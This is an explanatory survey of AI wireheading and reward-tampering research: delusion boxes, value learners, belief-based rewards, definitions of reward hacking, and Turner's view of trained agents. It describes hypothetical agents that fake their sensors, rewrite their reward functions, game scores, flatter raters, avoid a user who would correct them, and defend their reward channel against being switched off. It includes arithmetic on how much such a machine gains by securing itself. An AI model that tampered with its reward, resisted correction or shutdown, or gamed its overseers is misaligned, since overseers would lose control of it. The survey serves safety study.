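| 20 | 12 | 16 |
| 100 | 60 | 96 |

The agent should keep working if it has fewer than ten steps left and build the box if it has more than ten. If it has no last step and discounts future rewards by a factor γ, building is better when γ⁴ is greater than 0.6, or γ is above about 0.88.

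The agent might also doubt that the box will work. Suppose that it would find out after the four steps and could go back to its job. With 100 steps left and a probability p of success, building is worth

96 × (p + 0.6 × (1 − p))

This is more than 60 whenever p is greater than one in sixteen. A patient agent should try even a rather unpromising design.

The further ahead this agent plans, the more attractive the box becomes, because the downside comes first and the rewards continue. For people, foresight is usually a reason to refuse a drug, since the pleasure comes now and the harm later. Unlike Olds's rats, the agent doesn't need a first dose, because it can infer from its model of the world that a box would give it a reward of 1, and set out to build one.

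### Why the knowledge-seeker looks outside

The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that it would have thought improbable at the outset, because an improbable history rules out many candidate worlds. The delusion box can't supply such a history, because the agent wrote the code the box runs and so learns nothing new from the output.

Using the same illustrative numbers, the worlds with a box have a combined prior of one in sixteen. An agent that looks only at the box's output can learn that it lives in one of those worlds, but not which one, so the probability of its history never falls below one in sixteen. By observing the real environment, it can lower that probability towards one in a million, which improves its score. Ring and Orseau argued that the agent might switch the box on occasionally but would not use it consistently. Their argument is about a version of the agent that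 already knows which world it is in, but they expected the learning version to behave similarly.

The result also assumes that the box can't generate truly random observations, as Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). If it could, a knowledge-seeking agent might find static as surprising as anything it could observe in the real world.

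Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is the only one of the four that does what its designers intended, but few designers would want an agent that only seeks knowledge. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot's utility function would give it no reason to clean a floor it already understood, or to avoid an informative experiment that hurt someone.

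### An addict that stays alert

Hutter had expected the risk of death to deter AIXI from the equivalent of taking drugs. Ring and Orseau considered death in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read, change or delete the agent's program. They compared their agents with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code intact.

In the case they analysed, the reward-seeking agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that repeats a single action and sets the box to give a reward of 0 for ever. While its program is intact, it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Its score therefore equals the survival agent's score, so the two agents have the same best plan. The reward-seeking agent still uses the box despite the risk of death, but it also protects its program.

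The reinforcement-learning agent can also see threats coming, because it needs to fake only the reward and can leave its other observations unaltered. Ring and Orseau compared this with human drug use and noted that their agent, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can't see danger, which makes them more like Niven's Owen in his chair.

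Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to future systems in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an agent that could give itself the maximum reward at every step would also have to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. Until it could do so, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. By this argument, a wireheaded machine could be far more dangerous than an idle, contented one.

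Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and gave full proofs only where they could. They derived the equivalence with the survival agent from a special case, and thought it would hold more widely.

### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" appeared in the same 2011 conference volume. Dewey pointed out that a reinforcement learner's only goal is to maximise its reward, whatever its designers hope to get from it. If it finds a way to get the reward without doing what they wanted, it will use it.

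One remedy is to replace the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Because the history includes actions, a designer can give a high score to "swept the floor, then saw a clean floor" and a low score to "covered the sensor, then saw a clean floor". But the designer has to decide in advance how to score every history that might occur.

Dewey proposed that the agent should learn what to value instead. It starts with many candidate utility functions and a rule for how likely each one is to be correct, given what has happened. It scores a possible future as

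Σ P(U | history) × U(history)

where the sum is over the candidates U. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone should fly to your office if you are at work and to your house if you are at home, so it needs to find out which of the two is the right goal.

Much depends on the rule for P(U | history). Suppose that you are equally likely to be in either place, and that deliveries succeed 90% of the time at the house and 60% at the office. If the drone asks where you are and goes there, it expects a score of

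0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Now suppose the drone can also forge a message from you saying "I'm at home". If its rule treats any such message as proof, forging one and flying to the house scores 0.9, so the drone will do that. If the rule accounts for the drone having written the message itself, the message is no evidence of where you are. You are still only 50% likely to be at home, so forging the message and flying there scores 0.45, and the drone does better to ask.

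Dewey's proposal therefore moves the problem from the reward to the evidence about what is valuable. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) warn that some value learners would change their own sensory input to point to a utility function that is easier to satisfy. They tried to prevent this in their own design, value reinforcement learning, by restricting the agent's actions.

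### Hibbard's dogs

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, began with his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared whether they were happy, and judged this from his mental picture of the house rather than from what he could see. If he watched a film that evening, it would change his ideas about a make-believe world, not about his dogs.

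He proposed building agents in the same way. Such an agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. He demonstrated the idea with two small worlds. The simpler one works like a lamp that is either on or off. The lamp resets at random every fourth step and otherwise stays as it was. The agent has a sensor that shows the lamp's state, but it can override the sensor to show anything it likes. It scores a point when it correctly guesses the lamp's state one step ahead.

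During training, the agent learns that the lamp and the sensor are separate. If the sensor shows "on" and the agent overrides it for a step or two, the reading returns to "on" when the agent stops. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent's model has to include a lamp.

The agent can then compare two futures. If it leaves the sensor alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it can make every reading match its guess. But according to its model, the lamp will keep changing unseen, so in the long run its guesses will be right only half the time, and it scores that future at 0.5. An agent whose points depended on the sensor reading would score the same future at 1.

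The two formulas that Everitt and Hutter use for a single choice show where the difference comes from. For an action a that leads to a state of the world s and a received reward r, the values are

reward agent: Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

utility agent: Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

Suppose the agents can choose between honest work, which gives a reward of 0.6, and a box that gives a reward of 1, and that u measures the work actually done. Both agents make the same prediction, that the box will show a reward of 1 while the work goes undone. The reward agent chooses the box because its formula counts that 1. The utility agent's formula doesn't include r, so the fake signal adds nothing to the box's value. It compares 0.6 for the work with 0 for the box and chooses the work.

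### What the model has to get right

This works only if the agent's model represents the world and the sensor separately and includes the effect of the agent's own actions on the sensor. An agent that took the reading to be the lamp itself would willingly override it. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading. Hibbard's example is that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is true of gross errors, but a model could be good enough for nearly everything and still be wrong about one sensor.

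The agent's designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. They might specify a person called John Smith, with his address and photographs, and ask the agent to keep him healthy. The agent must then find something in its model that fits the description. If nothing fits, or several things do, the design fails or the agent has to keep looking. Everitt and Hutter considered this the main drawback of utility agents. An instruction such as "make humans happy" is hard to define and even harder to connect to the internals of a neural network that its designers can't read.

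Hibbard's agent avoids the box partly because its world is unpredictable and it needs fresh information. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would lose nothing by ignoring its sensors, so it would have little reason to avoid the box, though no reason to prefer it.

An agent could also escape these constraints by rewriting its utility function to favour the box. Hibbard proved that it wouldn't, provided the environment can't tamper with its program and it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Like Omohundro's argument, the proof applies to any utility function, including a reward-seeking agent's. His argument that the agents won't delude themselves rests on the two small worlds, and he acknowledged that he had no proof for a broad class of agents.

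### The conditional, and the person who refuses

The mathematics therefore supports Omohundro's distinction. An ideal agent will fake a signal it can easily control if its utility function measures that signal, but it will leave the signal alone if the function measures the state of the world and the agent's model represents faking as faking. The goal-seeking agent shows that removing the reward isn't enough.

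For some years the mathematics covered only particular cases. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future can't make a large difference to the utility. Without it, there may be no best plan. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, an agent that doesn't discount the future always does better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

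In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter remark that a reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not. The utility agent resembles Yudkowsky turning down Stock's pill, but Hibbard designed his agent by asking how people avoid deluding themselves, so the resemblance is not independent evidence about why people refuse such offers.

It also fits only people who refuse because they value things other than pleasure. These formulas give no extra weight to the status quo, and both agents know what they would be missing, since they know that the box gives exactly 1.

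The difference is larger after a first try. Hibbard allowed that a utility agent might switch the box on to see how it works. It would then switch the box off, because no signal can alter its utility function. The woman with the thalamic electrode had no such protection, because a person's rewards help to shape what she wants, whereas ideal agents have fixed values and learn only facts.

### Unlimited computation

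Trained systems are like the person in this respect, which is one reason to doubt that we can learn much about them from ideal agents. A more obvious reason is that ideal agents need far too much computing power. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes a limited version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one a fixed time t. Each cycle takes a time proportional to 2^l × t. With a limit of just 100 bits, the agent would have to consider more than 10³⁰ programs in every cycle. By 2012 researchers had built a much cruder approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker. These tasks are much easier than working out how to rewire a reward channel.

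Faster computers would narrow that gap, but the two kinds of system would still get their goals differently. AIXI maximises reward by definition. In a trained system, reward adjusts the program, and the adjusted program need not contain any prediction of reward. The cleaning robot came across its scrap of cloth by accident, but AIXI, with the same sensor, could have inferred what cloth would do and looked for some. Wyeth and Hutter add that the leading AI systems are now trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part.

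Bengio and colleagues similarly limit their claim to an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously", for which they call tampering the rational solution. If training produces such an agent, greater capability should make the box easier to reach and no less attractive. An agent that cares about the floor should instead understand its sensor better as it becomes more capable, and have a clearer reason to leave it alone. Ring and Orseau's arguments and Hibbard's examples can't be used to predict which kind of agent training will produce, because they start from an assumed utility function.

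## From wireheading to reward tampering: definitions and remedies, 2012 to 2021

Ring and Orseau could analyse a delusion box without a general definition of wireheading, because they had specified exactly what the box did. Discussion on LessWrong was harder. By 2012 contributors had applied the word to rats with electrodes, heroin users, people using Nozick's experience machine and programs that rewrite their own goals, so two people who disagreed about wireheading might have meant different things by it.

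That year a contributor who signed as Anja, probably Anja Heinisch, proposed a definition to cover all of these. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* described an attempt to replace AIXI's reward with a utility function.

### True and substitute utility

The definition assumes that agents rarely calculate what they really value, because that would take too long. They use a substitute that usually gives the right answer, much as pleasure roughly tracks what helped our ancestors reproduce. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from the world as it is, and its substitute utility, calculated from its model of the world. It wireheads *itself* if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps.

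By this standard, the cleaning robot under the sofa is wireheaded but has not wireheaded itself, because it came across the cloth by accident. It would have wireheaded itself if it had fetched a cloth to put over its sensor.

The definition is very broad. Its author wondered whether self-serving bias and confirmation bias might be weak forms of wireheading, since they make people feel better by distorting what they believe. That would make nearly everyone slightly wireheaded. It is also unclear what "true utility" means for a machine. A heroin user may have conflicting desires, and we can ask which she would rather act on. But a program that maximises its reward register is doing exactly what its code specifies, as one commenter pointed out, and the conflict is between the program and the people who wrote it.

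Yampolskiy went further in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, defining wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of acting on the world in the ways that normally earn the reward. His human examples include caffeine, counterfeit money, hacking a school's computer to change one's grades, and sex with contraception. He also described an indirect form, in which an agent leaves its reward system alone but feeds it false sights and sounds, as people do with films and novels. This category includes both Owen Jennison and anyone who reads fiction, which makes it too broad to be much use in designing a machine.

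But the wide definition led Yampolskiy to identify failures that the example of a rat pressing a lever leaves out. A machine could swap its goal for an easier one. It could raise the points it gives itself for an action from one to a million, which would also distort that action's value relative to all the others. Or it could earn its reward for making people happy by altering them to be content with the world as it was.

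*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used "wireheading" much more narrowly, for one of several kinds of reward hacking. In its examples of reward hacking, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes, because its designers could only reward what it sees. If it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

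"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) reserved the term "wireheading" for one form of reward hacking, in which an agent tampers with the hardware that computes its reward. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with it. The paper suggested that this would be especially hard to prevent. It singled out cases where a person supplies the reward as the most worrying, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

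The looser usage survived in The Next Web (2021), which described a kitchen robot that pours cleaning fluid down the sink to meet a quota, called this wireheading, and gave "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as other names for the same glitch. Under the 2016 classification, this would be only a case of Goodhart's law, because the robot hasn't tampered with the meter, which correctly measures how much fluid it has used.

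### Barometers and domes

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed some of the early remedies for wireheading, tried to define it in 2019 by working through a series of cases. In *Defining AI wireheading*, he imagined an AI whose task is to raise the air pressure. The AI might rewrite its own reward counter, change the signal on the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who control that signal. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them all to high readings, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong thought all of these were clearly wireheading.

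Armstrong then imagined that the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would be a disaster that nobody who asked for higher pressure wanted, but the pressure would actually rise. He concluded that an AI can badly misread its instructions without wireheading. By his definition, an AI wireheads when it is meant to pursue a goal but instead takes over a "narrow measurement channel" for that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it.

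"Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. A barometer is tiny compared with the atmosphere, so building a dome around it counts as wireheading. A dome around the whole planet would not count, because pumping air into it would do the job. If the small domes grew until they merged, they would stop counting as wireheading at some point, and Armstrong accepted that some cases are ambiguous. One commenter doubted that such cases would come up much, because few simple goals seem likely to have medium-sized domes as their best solution.

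Armstrong objected that the 2012 definition covers nearly every case of Goodhart's law. It even covers the carbon dioxide example if the AI's model of the world leaves out what air is made of.

Armstrong's own definition of wireheading depends on what people wanted. If two programs are competing for a high score and nobody cares how they get it, one that takes over the scoreboard is not wireheading. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the course. Armstrong thought this probably wasn't wireheading either, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. Circling for points would come closer to wireheading in a city-building game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to sum up how well someone runs a whole city.

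Tom Everitt, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, commented that he had stopped using the word "wireheading". He used "reward hacking" for any case in which the reward an agent receives doesn't match how well it has done the task. He divided this into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering, in which it changes that process. The boat in CoastRunners is gaming its reward, while an AI that rewrites its reward counter is tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike, David Krueger, Everitt and others, had already made the same division. Everitt argued for the new terms because a reader can guess what "reward function tampering" means without looking it up.

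Wireheading and other reward hacking don't always have the same remedy, though another commenter questioned separating them on the grounds that the cure is always a reward function that matches the real goal. A better reward function would have stopped the boat from circling, and Leike and colleagues thought that improving the reward model could in principle solve gaming, though they weren't sure it would in practice. But even a perfect reward function doesn't help once the agent has replaced it. Africa and Ting likewise think that the reward hacking seen so far in language models calls for more carefully designed objectives, while wireheading calls for systems that can't gain control of their own reward signals.

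The domes show that the distinction between gaming and tampering can also be unclear. Every barometer inside a dome correctly measures the pressure around it. One could say that the AI has tampered with the measurements, or that its designers made a mistake when they rewarded barometer readings instead of the weather.

### Would a wireheaded machine be harmless?

Some writers expected a wireheaded machine to be as harmless as Niven's Owen Jennison. Yampolskiy reports the view that any system able to understand and change itself would reward itself directly and stop doing anything useful. If that is right, nobody would have a reason to pay for such a system.

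Eurisko did something similar. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

In *how likely is wireheading*, Tomasik also makes a biological version of the argument, observing that animals able to fake their reward signals put their effort into that instead of acting effectively in the world, so natural selection works against them. Yampolskiy suggests that wireheading machines might likewise fall behind when competing for resources, but he doubts that this would restrain a superintelligent machine with no rivals.

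The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a modest goal can make a capable machine dangerous. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, checking again is always slightly better than stopping, because it can still raise the probability that there really are ten by recounting, building better instruments and acquiring the resources to do so.

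A machine that has taken control of its own reward is in a similar position because, as Bengio and colleagues argue, somebody might still undo the tampering. Yampolskiy writes that the machine might kill people to protect its reward channel, and notes that it would be doing exactly what its programmers told it to do.

How much it would gain by defending itself depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 today and every day after that until somebody interrupts it, which happens with probability q each day. If γ is its daily discount factor, the expected total is

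1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

If a machine doesn't discount future reward (γ = 1) and faces a 1% daily risk, its expected total reward is 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the total to 1,000, so the machine would come out ahead even if it gave up months of reward to secure itself. With γ = 0.9, the same precautions raise the total only from about 9.2 to 9.9, a gain of less than one day's reward.

Both sides can be right about different machines. A machine that cares only about the next few moments might stay inactive, and the reading group's notes also suggest short time horizons and goals that take little to satisfy as ways to keep an AI from grabbing resources. Eurisko was harmless in its "dead" state because its rules could not look ahead, but a system with the same goal that could plan ahead would have had a reason to keep Lenat from restarting it.

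The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the reading group quotes, objects that stories about AI taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. The argument about reward doesn't require ambition, only that the machine values future reward and can recognize what threatens that reward. Pinker's point does apply to the assumption that the machine values reward, since intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will.

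### Locks, trip wires and Gandhi's pill

The obvious remedy is to deny the agent access to its reward function, as Lenat did with his protected code. Yampolskiy thought this would work for early systems, but expected a superintelligent one to break the protection or get someone else to do it. He also doubted that letting the agent edit its reward function and resetting it soon afterward would work, because the agent could keep making temporary edits.

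*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offers several partial measures. Designers could cap the reward, which would discourage far-fetched schemes for enormous rewards but wouldn't stop a robot from closing its eyes. They could try to keep the agent from learning how its reward is computed, or leave an obvious weakness in the system as a trip wire and shut the agent down if it exploited it. However, a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and exploit a different weakness.

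Other remedies are meant to remove the desire to tamper. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi to show why an advanced machine might choose not to wirehead. Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone, would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he knows he would then kill people.

Yampolskiy replied that a real agent that finds a pill doesn't know what the pill does. Suppose the agent predicts the effects of changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy. The chance that it makes 100 such decisions without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 1,000 decisions it is less than one in 20,000. Since a superintelligent machine might make trillions of decisions a second, he thought it would go wrong almost as soon as it started running.

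The arithmetic is right, but few of a machine's decisions would be about changing its reward function. The machine could also reject any change whose effects it couldn't predict, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001, just as most people would refuse an unlabelled pill. The argument is more convincing for machines that have to keep modifying themselves to improve.

Yampolskiy also thought that people with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi or Mother Teresa, are practically immune to wireheading, while those who have no great goal, or have lost one, are more at risk. Gil Hamilton reasons the same way about Owen, and both arguments have the same weakness. Commitment may well keep someone from starting, but the patient with the thalamic electrode cared about her family and still spent whole days at the dial.

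### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter looked for an agent that people could train with rewards but that would have no reason to fake them. They began by splitting the reward in two. In their model, a judge looks at the state of the world *s* and issues an inner reward ř = u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. On its way to the agent, this passes through a self-delusion function d, so that the agent receives

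r = d(ř)

If the sensor is accurate, d leaves the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has rewired the sensor to always read 1, d maps every inner reward to 1. In both cases, the agent sees only r.

Instead of valuing r for itself, the agent treats it as evidence about u\*. Like Dewey's value learner, it starts with candidate utility functions and a probability for each. When it gets reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that would have given some other reward there. It scores an action a by

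V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × P(u | s, r) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and candidates.

This change alone does not affect the agent's behaviour. After a reward of r in state s, the only candidate utility functions left are those with u(s) = r, so the expected utility is always r. Everitt and Hutter proved that the agent behaves just like one that maximises reward.

They illustrated the problem with a game of chess. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the goal of winning (u₁) and 1/3 to the goal of losing (u₂). A neutral position is worth 0 under both, while a lost game is worth −1 under u₁ and +1 under u₂. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to read 1, changing the evidence to favour the goal that is easier to satisfy. Because only u₂ would give a reward of 1 for a lost game, the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose and gives this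 plan the maximum score of 1.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restricted which actions the agent may take. The agent can predict its reward in two ways. It can ask what its sensor will show, which gives a probability B(r | s), or it can ask what reward its candidate utility functions imply, which gives C(r | s). An action is allowed only if the two predictions agree in every state it might lead to:

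B(r | s) = C(r | s)

With the fixed sensor, the agent is certain to see a 1 after losing, but its candidates imply only a one-third chance of a 1. The predictions disagree, so it may not take that action. It may lose with an honest sensor, because both predictions then give a one-third chance of +1 and a two-thirds chance of −1. But that plan is now worth

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3

which is less than the 0 it gets from the neutral position, so the agent has no reason to lose.

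Everitt and Hutter explain the idea with a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change a person's opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should. Someone who also plans to hold a picture of milk in front of their eyes knows in advance what they will see, so they learn nothing from it. When the chess agent decides to check a sensor that hasn't been tampered with, it likewise expects its confidence in u₂ to stay at one-third on average. Under the constraint, r drops out of the formula, and the agent judges each action by the state it leads to.

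They tested this in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions (honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3). An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. The constrained agent calculated probabilities for ten candidate utility functions, and under most settings its rule allowed it to choose only states with an honest sensor.

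The method has several limits:

- The proof covers an agent that takes one action and gets one reward.
- Somebody has to make the two predictions agree to begin with, using states in which the sensor is known to be honest. Two well-chosen states were enough for ten utility functions, but nobody knows how many a realistic agent would need.
- The rule doesn't forbid every kind of delusion. In the neutral position both candidates imply a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The agent has no incentive to break its sensor in this way, but it might do so by accident.
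- One of the candidates might be that high readings are good in themselves. A faked reading fits that candidate as well as an honest one does, so no evidence will ever count against it. The designers have to leave it out or make it very improbable from the start.

### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked when tampering would be an instrumental goal, that is, a means to more reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it receives.

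They use causal influence diagrams, in which a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward it is trying to maximise, and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first may affect the second, while dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can use something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. If no such path exists, the agent has no incentive to tamper with that thing, but a path alone doesn't prove that an incentive exists.

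Their example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

where the weights D and K are each +1 or −1. The right values are D = +1 and K = −1, but the program starts with them the wrong way round, so it rewards rocks. Two tiles on the grid control the weights, and stepping on a tile flips its weight. A third tile represents the user, who sets both weights correctly when the agent passes.

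The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the agents in the paper end up as follows:

| How the agent judges the future | Final D and K | In the goal area | Reward received per step | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will receive | +1, +1 | Diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| By its present weights, allowing for later changes to them | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
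| By its present weights, ignoring later changes | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary reward maximiser flips D, avoids the user and collects everything. It gets the highest possible reward, 3, by tampering with the reward function.

The other two agents use an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had designed a program able to rewrite all of its own code. At each moment, the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function. Flipping D then gains it nothing, because it still counts a diamond as −1 when planning. A commenter on *clarifying wireheading terminology* recommends the same approach for a cleaning robot, which would reject plans to interfere with its reward because it judges them by its current values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compares this to people, who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they were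 taking it but don't want to become addicts.

The agent that allows for later changes also foresees that meeting the user will change its weights. It would then start pushing diamonds into the goal area and rocks out of it, which is bad by its present weights, so it walks around the user and collects rocks indefinitely. As Omohundro argued, the agent resists having its goal changed, much as Gandhi refuses the pill. But its goal was wrong to start with, and by the user's standard it does even worse than the agent that tampers.

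The third agent chooses each action as if its weights will never change. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the user, who happens to be in its way. When it passes the user, the weights change, and from then on it pursues diamonds, even if it has to remove rocks it has just pushed in. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents or vandals. Designers have to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its goal or that they can correct it.

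All this assumes that nothing else responds to the agent's reward function. If other agents could read it, the agent might have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that allows for later changes might also have a reason to alter a weight if the user's reaction could reveal something useful.

Everitt and colleagues describe two further designs that plan for corrections without resisting them. In the first, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about a hidden, intended reward function, much as the chess agent treats its rewards. On the grid, it visits the user as early as it can and then fetches the diamond. In the second, the agent calculates what its weights would have been if it had followed a fixed, safe course, such as going to the user and staying there. It works out that the user would have set them to favour diamonds, and acts on that.

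Both designs give the agent a reason to find out more about what the user wants. This is usually good, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The design that learns from corrections also requires its designers to specify in advance how the user's behaviour reflects the user's goals. Designers usually assume that people act more or less rationally, but this doesn't help the agent interpret corrections that it has tampered with.

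### False inputs

An agent can leave its reward function unchanged but feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is another example.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it can see in the goal area. Each time the agent steps on one particular tile, a fake diamond is added to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. After four visits, fake diamonds fill the view, and the agent can go to the goal area and receive a reward of 4, while the single real diamond would earn it 1.

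One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and seen. Such a function could give a reward only if the agent took the right steps to the diamond and then stopped. This function certainly exists, but anyone who could write it could more easily program the steps directly.

Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call belief-based reward. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the diamonds as input instead of the camera image. An agent that has learned to predict its observations has a reason to track where the real diamonds are, because a fifth visit to the tile clears the lens and shows them again.

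The reward function must then be able to read the agent's beliefs, but the format of those beliefs may change. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the first number would now encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipated such changes would have a reason to keep its model of the world unchanged, even if new training would make the model more accurate.

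The agent's need for information also limits input tampering. If it steers by the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens with fake diamonds leaves it unable to see where it is going. Designers who give the reward function a separate camera, perhaps for security, remove this deterrent.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a suitable combination of these designs leaves an agent with no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. None of the designs ensures that the reward function is correct, so reward gaming remains possible.

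### Four hard cases

Drug use and flattery are harder to classify than an edited program. On Armstrong's definition, whether taking a drug counts as wireheading depends on what the person was trying to achieve, even though it looks like a direct analogue. Someone who only wants to feel good for an evening isn't wireheading, because they haven't manipulated a measure of anything else. We also can't tell an addict's goal from behavior alone. In a discussion of an earlier post, Armstrong pointed out that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin. He added that with his own, much milder addiction to news, he had done things while knowing before, during and after that he didn't want to do them.

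Flattery is hard to classify because the measurement may still be accurate in one sense. Suppose an AI earns reward from a person's ratings and learns to compliment her. She really is more pleased, and her ratings accurately reflect that. This is fine if the goal was to please her, but if it was to do good work, the AI has taken control of the ratings that were supposed to measure the quality of that work.

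The table applies each definition to four cases. Some of the entries are inferences, since few of these writers discuss flattery directly.

| Definition | Drug use | Fooled sensor | Edited reward program | Flattered human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2012 | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading, if ratings rise and the work doesn't improve |
| Yampolskiy | Wireheading | Indirect wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading |
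| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Only a comparison | Wireheading if the agent alters the sensor, but not if it closes its eyes | Wireheading | Unclear, though coercing the rater counts |
| *Defining AI wireheading* | Depends on the person's goal | Wireheading | Wireheading | Probably wireheading, since threats count |
| Everitt and colleagues | Reward function tampering | Input tampering | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering, if the ratings train the reward function |

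## Do trained agents want reward? The argument from people who refuse, from 2022

Everitt and colleagues designed their remedies for agents that plan ahead to maximise a reward function. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, had believed that ordinary training produces agents that try to get as much reward as they can. He thinks many textbook authors believe this too. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training probably doesn't produce such agents. He used people as part of his evidence, because the brain's reward circuitry trains them too, yet most of them don't wirehead.

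Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

### What reward strengthens

Turner starts with credit assignment, the process by which a learning algorithm estimates which decisions led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. If someone enjoys a slice of pizza with friends after thinking that the shop was close by and the evening would be fun, the reward strengthens those thoughts a little, along with the routine for taking out a wallet. It would strengthen the thought "this will set off my reward circuitry" only in someone who was thinking it. Turner accepts that somebody who regularly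 ate pizza for that reason would drift towards wireheading.

Turner's next premise is that an agent in early training is mostly occupied with its task. In his example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens the computations that deal with them. To the objection that the robot might also be thinking about reward, Turner replies that if the room were blue, one could equally ask whether it was thinking about blue walls, since it would see them before every reward too. He proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to make the word less suggestive, and asks why a robot that cares about rubbish would want to update its cognition.

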